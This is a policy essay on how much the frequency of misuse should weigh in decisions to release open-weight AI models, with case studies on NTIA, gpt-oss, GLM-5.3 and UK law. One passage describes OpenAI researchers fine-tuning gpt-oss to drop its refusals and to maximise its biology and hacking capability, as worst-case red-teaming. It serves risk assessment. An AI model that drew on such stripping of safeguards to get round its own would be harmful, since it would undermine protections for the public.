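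Without some estimate of probability, precaution could also rule out almost any useful model, since almost any could conceivably contribute to a disaster, and even a tiny chance of a severe enough disaster outweighs every benefit. At a rate of one in a billion, the catastrophe in the example would contribute 100 units, and abusive images would again be the main concern. A defensible rule therefore has to specify which capabilities count, how a developer should test for them, and how much they must add to what someone could do without the model.

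Some people require strong evidence only for regulation. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote seventeen researchers who argue that governments should have strong evidence of risk before adopting "highly committal policy". Releasing a powerful model's weights is also highly committal, more so than a six-month delay, so the same principle would require strong evidence that the release is safe.

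### Severe harm to identifiable victims

A low rate of misuse does not by itself justify releasing a model openly, although people sometimes cite it as a defence of open models. If ten million people who only make landscapes start using the model in the example, the rate of abusive image-making falls from 1% to about 0.09%, but there are still 10,000 misusers and their victims are no better off. The new users matter to the release decision only if the benefits they receive can justify the harm to other people.

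Adding up benefits and harms assumes that enough small gains can outweigh a severe harm to one person. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejected this assumption with the example of a technician who is trapped at a television station during a World Cup match and is suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt the broadcast for millions of viewers. Scanlon argued that we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching.

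Governments accept some deaths in return for widely shared benefits, for instance when they build roads, but most people who face the risks of roads also use them. The risk of sexual deepfakes falls disproportionately on women and girls, as the celebrity variants on Civitai suggest, and many of them get nothing from the model. This makes it harder to argue that releasing the model is fair to everyone it puts at risk.

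People who disagree about this can still agree that developers should prevent harm when they easily can, even if the rate of misuse is low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing harmful examples from training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added later, though it may also weaken useful abilities. If such filtering halved the added harm from abusive images and lost 5% of the benefits, it would prevent 1,500 units of harm and lose 250 units of benefit. The fair comparison is then between releasing the filtered model and not releasing it, because releasing the unfiltered model is worse than both on any view that gives the victims much weight.

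The fact that someone else's model would have caused the same harm doesn't necessarily excuse a developer either. Williams and colleagues compare this defence to one that asbestos companies might make. If a worker was exposed at five mines, and exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer, each company could truthfully say that its precautions would not have saved him, but some courts would hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning could apply when several models contribute to NCII of one person.

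### Acting on a range

Most estimates of misuse are ranges, and the middle of a range can be a poor guide. It is better to start by working out the rate of misuse at which the decision would change. In the example, with benefits of 5,000 units and no other harm, the release is worthwhile if fewer than about 1.7% of users make abusive images. An estimate of 0.7% to 1.4% is therefore precise enough to decide, but if the estimate is 0.2% to 5%, better data could be valuable.

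With 3,000 units subtracted for abusive images, the release is worthwhile only if the rate of catastrophic misuse is below one in 50 million. Suppose two equally credible experts put that rate at one in a billion and one in ten million. Someone who picks the middle value on a logarithmic scale, one in 100 million, gets an expected harm of 1,000 units and releases the model. Someone who averages the harms implied by the two rates, 100 and 10,000 units, gets 5,050 and withholds it.

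Averaging the harms is correct if both experts are equally likely to be right. But the higher estimate then determines almost the whole result, so a careless high guess could block any release. Decision-makers therefore need to examine how each expert reached an estimate before weighting the two equally.

Another approach avoids probabilities and compares the worst mistakes. Releasing the model when the rate is one in ten million would lead to a net loss of 8,000 units, while withholding it when the rate is one in a billion would forgo a net gain of 1,900. Someone who wants to avoid the larger mistake would withhold the model. But this method depends on a realistic range of rates. The survey of 3,000 users could not rule out rates up to 0.1%, and a survey of 3,000 spelling-checker users would leave the same upper bound, so treating that bound as a realistic worst case would also require banning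 the spelling checker.

Tse and colleagues say that estimates of the risk remaining after safeguards are more uncertain for open-weight models than for hosted ones, and that developers should account for this uncertainty when they report and use the estimates. At a minimum, a developer could publish the range of its estimate, the value at which its decision would change, and its reasons for thinking the true risk is above or below that value.

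### When waiting for better data is worth the cost

Waiting is worthwhile if the new information might change the decision and the delay doesn't lose too much of the benefit. Suppose, leaving catastrophes aside, that there is an 80% chance that 0.5% of users will make abusive images, adding 1,500 units of harm, and a 20% chance that 5% will, adding 15,000. A six-month study would show which rate is right, but the delay would reduce the 5,000 units of benefit by 10%.

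| Choice | Net result if the rate is 0.5% | Net result if the rate is 5% | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | +3,500 | −10,000 | +800 |
| Wait, then release only if the rate is low | +3,000 | 0 | +2,400 |
| Offer a hosted model now and withdraw it if the rate is high | +3,500 | −1,000 | +2,600 |

The third row assumes, generously, that a hosted model has the same benefits and rates of misuse as an open-weight model, and that a tenth of the benefit and harm occurs before the developer withdraws it. Under these assumptions, releasing first and learning from experience is slightly better than waiting. For an open-weight model, which the developer can't withdraw, waiting gives three times the expected result of releasing immediately. Waiting would remain the better choice as long as the delay removed less than half the benefits.

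Developers can combine frequency and severity by hosting a model for a period before releasing its weights. Casper and colleagues recommend this staged deployment because it lets developers watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans. Data from the hosted period would probably understate later misuse, since people who want to avoid monitoring have a reason to wait for the weights. So although a high rate of misuse during that period would be a good reason to stop, a low rate would be weaker evidence that release was safe.

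The value of waiting also depends on what other developers do. If a competitor releases a similar model during the six months, the study will prevent less harm, and the developer may also lose most of its users because of the delay.

For catastrophic misuse, waiting for prevalence data is usually pointless. Six months of records would almost certainly contain no cases whether the rate was one in ten million or one in a billion. In the example of abusive images, a study that couldn't distinguish the two rates would reduce the expected result of release from 800 units to 300. A delay makes more sense if developers use it to test for dangerous capabilities, or if governments use it to strengthen defences such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

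Governments can require developers to collect evidence without first deciding which models are too dangerous to release. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell distinguish rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it, much as food law distinguishes bans on ingredients from nutrition labels. They accept that limited evidence can be a reason to postpone rules about what developers may do. But they consider it a reason to introduce requirements such as risk assessments and incident reports sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less.

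## How release decisions have used evidence of misuse

In their best-documented decisions about open-weight models, governments and developers have relied on tests of what a model can do, comparisons with models people already have, or rules about what a program is for. They made these decisions without estimating how many people misuse the models. A misuse rate would have made no difference to some of the decisions, and nobody had one for the others.

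### NTIA's plan to monitor the risks

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that included a request for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The telecommunications agency NTIA collected 332 public comments and published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. NTIA found the evidence too weak either to justify restricting model weights or to rule out ever restricting them. It advised the government to monitor the risks in the meantime, and argued that a ban would cut off some of the evidence needed to decide whether restrictions are justified.

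For each risk, the government would choose one or more indicators, set a threshold for each, and list possible responses in advance. It would encourage developers to submit to audits, or compel them if necessary, and fund research on how people use the models. It would also track what NTIA called the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and open models matching it.

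The frequency of misuse played only a small part in NTIA's monitoring plan. NTIA listed ten features that could help identify the models most in need of monitoring, including the number of people, organisations and systems that use a model or are affected by it. That number would supply a denominator for a rate of misuse, but the list doesn't include the number of misusers.

In NTIA's worked example, a model helps someone build a weapon, and the two indicators are how much training the person would need with the model's help and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could build the weapon using materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, the responsible agency would consider restricting either the models or the materials. Neither indicator depends on how many people have tried. That makes sense for weapons, because governments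 don't want to wait for attempts, but less sense for scams or sexual deepfakes, which are common enough to count. NTIA gave no example of an indicator for those.

The plan mostly left out image generators because they were too small. The executive order covered models with at least "tens of billions" of parameters, and NTIA excluded any below 10 billion. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people were already using to make CSAM, has 860 million. NTIA judged that open models had increased the risk of CSAM and NCII beyond what closed models and older technology made possible, but its recommendations didn't directly cover the small models responsible. The best-documented misuse therefore had little influence on the main conclusion.

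NTIA also admitted that the US government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks. President Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and according to *Beyond the Binary*, the country still had no enforceable rules specifically for open-weight models that July. Waiting for evidence is a reasonable policy only if someone is collecting it. An agency could have kept NTIA's indicators without the order, but it is unclear whether any did.

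### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated possible harm by measuring how often a model refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what happens after release, because users can train the model to stop refusing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how, before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers tried to act as an attacker would.

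OpenAI researchers first rewarded gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. This did not noticeably reduce its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system. They were simulating an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch.

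They compared the maliciously trained model with OpenAI's hosted model o3 and with three open-weight models from Chinese companies. It beat o3 by one point on one of their own biology tests and scored lower on the others. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

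Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was already available. They say this conclusion contributed to the decision to release the model. They did not give the other open models the same malicious training, so the true difference between those models and the released one may be smaller than they measured.

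These tests estimate how much a capable attacker could get out of the model. They don't measure how many such attackers there are, or how many ordinary users would ask for help with a scam. Two models could have the same scores but very different rates of misuse, for example because one runs on a laptop and the other needs a rack of expensive chips.

If a release adds nothing to what attackers can already do, the number of attackers is irrelevant, since any number multiplied by zero is zero. A "small amount" is different. Take the invented release with 5,000 units of benefit, where a catastrophe does a million units of harm. Suppose ten people want to cause one, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 0.90% to 0.91%. The expected added harm is

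10 × 0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 units

and the release looks worthwhile. If a hundred people want to cause one, the added harm is 10,000 units and it doesn't. The test results would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's comparison was a good reason to think the added risk was low, but it left an assumption about the number of attackers unstated.

### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues try to give developers a more general method for assessing a possible release, using four dimensions. Deployment environment is where and under what oversight people will use the model. Threat source is who might cause harm with it, and enabling capability is what they could do after modifying it. Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand the harm, for instance because companies that make synthetic DNA check their orders. A release crosses the threshold when the combined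 risk from the first three dimensions exceeds what society can withstand.

The assessment puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even for variants without safeguards, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict or stage access, perhaps by hosting the model or giving it only to vetted researchers. In the red zone, it should suspend the release.

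A misuse rate could inform the judgement about threat sources or the deployment environment, but the method does not require one. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" and give no numbers for combining the dimensions, so two careful developers could easily put the same model in different zones.

They call for treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can get it and nobody can revoke their access, but they don't specify how much lower. In effect, the lower threshold substitutes for the missing misuse rate, since a developer that cannot see what people do with the weights should assume they will do worse things than its monitored customers. The right adjustment depends on how much more common misuse is among users of downloaded models than among users of hosted services, and plausible values for that ratio differ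 by a factor of 100.

Tse and colleagues call monitoring after release "methodologically underdeveloped" and note that developers acknowledge the gap. They want whatever monitoring exists to guide the development of the next model. But their list of changes that should prompt a developer to repeat its tests includes only changes to the model or its release, such as new training data, new tools or a new form of access. It omits a sharp rise in observed misuse, which I would expect to be near the top, at least for a developer about to release a successor.

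The framework also covers only general-purpose models near the frontier of capability, so, like NTIA's recommendations, it does not cover small image generators.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

Z.AI's own release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's example of staged access. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training continued. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the model completed 105 of 869 tasks within two hours. Its predecessor completed 29, and two leading hosted models completed 181 and 216. On CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, slightly above both hosted models.

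On 14 August, Z.AI announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues write that vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI offered broader access through its own service, and last it released the weights. Z.AI published them on 28 August.

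The delay was a response to test scores. Two weeks with vetted partners could not have produced a useful estimate of the misuse rate, because security companies are among the users least likely to misuse a model. The delay may still have been valuable, since it let defenders use the model before attackers had their own copies.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary precautions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration lasts as long as the service does, and a company could use the resulting records to estimate misuse. Z.AI has a download count, which was 410,074 for one month on Hugging Face. The number of people running the model themselves must be much smaller than that, because its 753 billion parameters are far too many for an ordinary home computer.

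IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that the GLM-5.3 licence also requires an organisation with annual revenue above $10 billion to pass a security review before offering the model to others as a service. Very large hosting companies are the most likely to keep good logs already, while a small company that sells access to hackers would not need a review.

### British advice and a British law

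In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute rated ways of managing these risks. They considered two especially important: filtering harmful material out of the training data, and audits in which outside testers can modify the model to find the worst it could do. They described the ratings as best guesses.

Neither of these measures requires knowing how many people misuse models. A developer has to filter its data before the model exists, so it needs to know which kinds of harm to worry about. An audit measures what a model can do. Evidence of actual use matters more for some of the Institute's other suggestions, such as staged deployment and watermarks. The Institute also suggests withdrawing a harmful model from download and publishing a safer replacement, so that people have less reason to keep the old one.

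The Crime and Policing Act 2026 made it an offence to possess a program made to produce child sexual abuse material. Mai and colleagues explain that the Act also covers creating or distributing such a program, and that it has a similar offence for non-consensual intimate imagery. Both offences depend on what the program's maker intended.

Prosecutors therefore do not need to estimate how common misuse is. An add-on file built to make abuse images is illegal even if it has only one user, but a general image model is not illegal even if 10,000 of its ten million users make such images and it leads to far more harm. The offence presumably does not apply to Wan, for example, despite its popularity on the 4chan board.

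American states have written similar laws without an estimate of how common misuse is. Texas prohibits developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM. Minnesota's law applies regardless of intent and prohibits websites and software that let users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person, unless doing so takes substantial skill.

The frequency of misuse did affect whether legislators acted. Mai and colleagues write that a surge in AI-generated abuse imagery prompted a series of legal reforms. They cite the IWF's figure of a 26,385% rise in videos, from a starting count of only 13. The case for a law against programs built to generate abuse imagery would be just as strong if the rise had been 200%, because these programs have no legitimate use to weigh against the harm.

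The Act may also give developers of image models better evidence. It lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM, which would otherwise risk breaking the law. When Mai and colleagues wrote, this defence was not yet in operation, and the United States had no equivalent. Until such testing is possible, developers can't check directly whether their image models can produce CSAM, the ability that matters most, whereas OpenAI could check directly for abilities in biology.

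### If misuse had been ten times rarer or more common

The table gives a best guess at whether each decision would have changed if the true rate of misuse had been very different, with everything else the same.

| Decision | Main basis | Misuse ten times rarer | Misuse ten times more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA's advice not to restrict weights | Too little evidence of marginal risk | No change | Perhaps, if someone had measured it |
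| OpenAI's release of gpt-oss | Worst-case tests and comparison with other models | No change | Probably no change |
| Z.AI's delay of GLM-5.3 | Scores on hacking tests | No change | Probably no change |
| Britain's ban on abuse-image generators | The purpose of the program | No change | No change to the offence, but perhaps more policing |

The decisions depended little on the rate of misuse, partly because the people making them did not know it. A tenfold difference in the rate could still have changed whether a decision was right. In the invented example of an image model, abusive images added 3,000 units of harm against 5,000 units of benefit. Ten times as much misuse would add 30,000 units of harm, and releasing the model would clearly be a mistake.

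Ignoring the observed rate of misuse is easier to defend for biological weapons and other catastrophes, because no feasible survey could measure that rate. Developers of hosted models have faced the same problem, and have acted without needing evidence that anyone had attempted such misuse. According to *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create a biological weapon.

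That defence does not extend to sexual deepfakes. Most of the evidence about how often people misuse open-weight models concerns image generators, whereas OpenAI and Z.AI tested models that write text and code. A developer of an image model has much more evidence for estimating the frequency of misuse, even though the estimates are poor, and much less excuse for leaving frequency out.

### Releases that changed after people misused them

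Companies have occasionally withdrawn releases because of observed misuse. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled the code repository for VibeVoice, an open speech generator it had published the month before. The company said it had found people using the tool in ways inconsistent with its stated intent. Other developers had already copied the files and continued to share them.

Civitai's removal of model variants depicting real people is a larger case, though Civitai is a distributor and did not develop the underlying models. It removed the variants under pressure from payment processors and new laws. There is no sign that Civitai estimated how many downloaders were making abusive images, or that it would have kept the variants if the number had been small.

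A company doesn't always need to know the rate of misuse before it acts, because a few clear cases may be enough to justify removing a tool that has little legitimate use or that it can easily replace with a safer version. The decision is harder for a widely used model, because removing it also affects lawful users, and the company would need some idea of how many users are lawful and how many are not. Microsoft did not say how many misusers it had found, so other developers can't use the case to decide how much misuse should lead them to withdraw a model.
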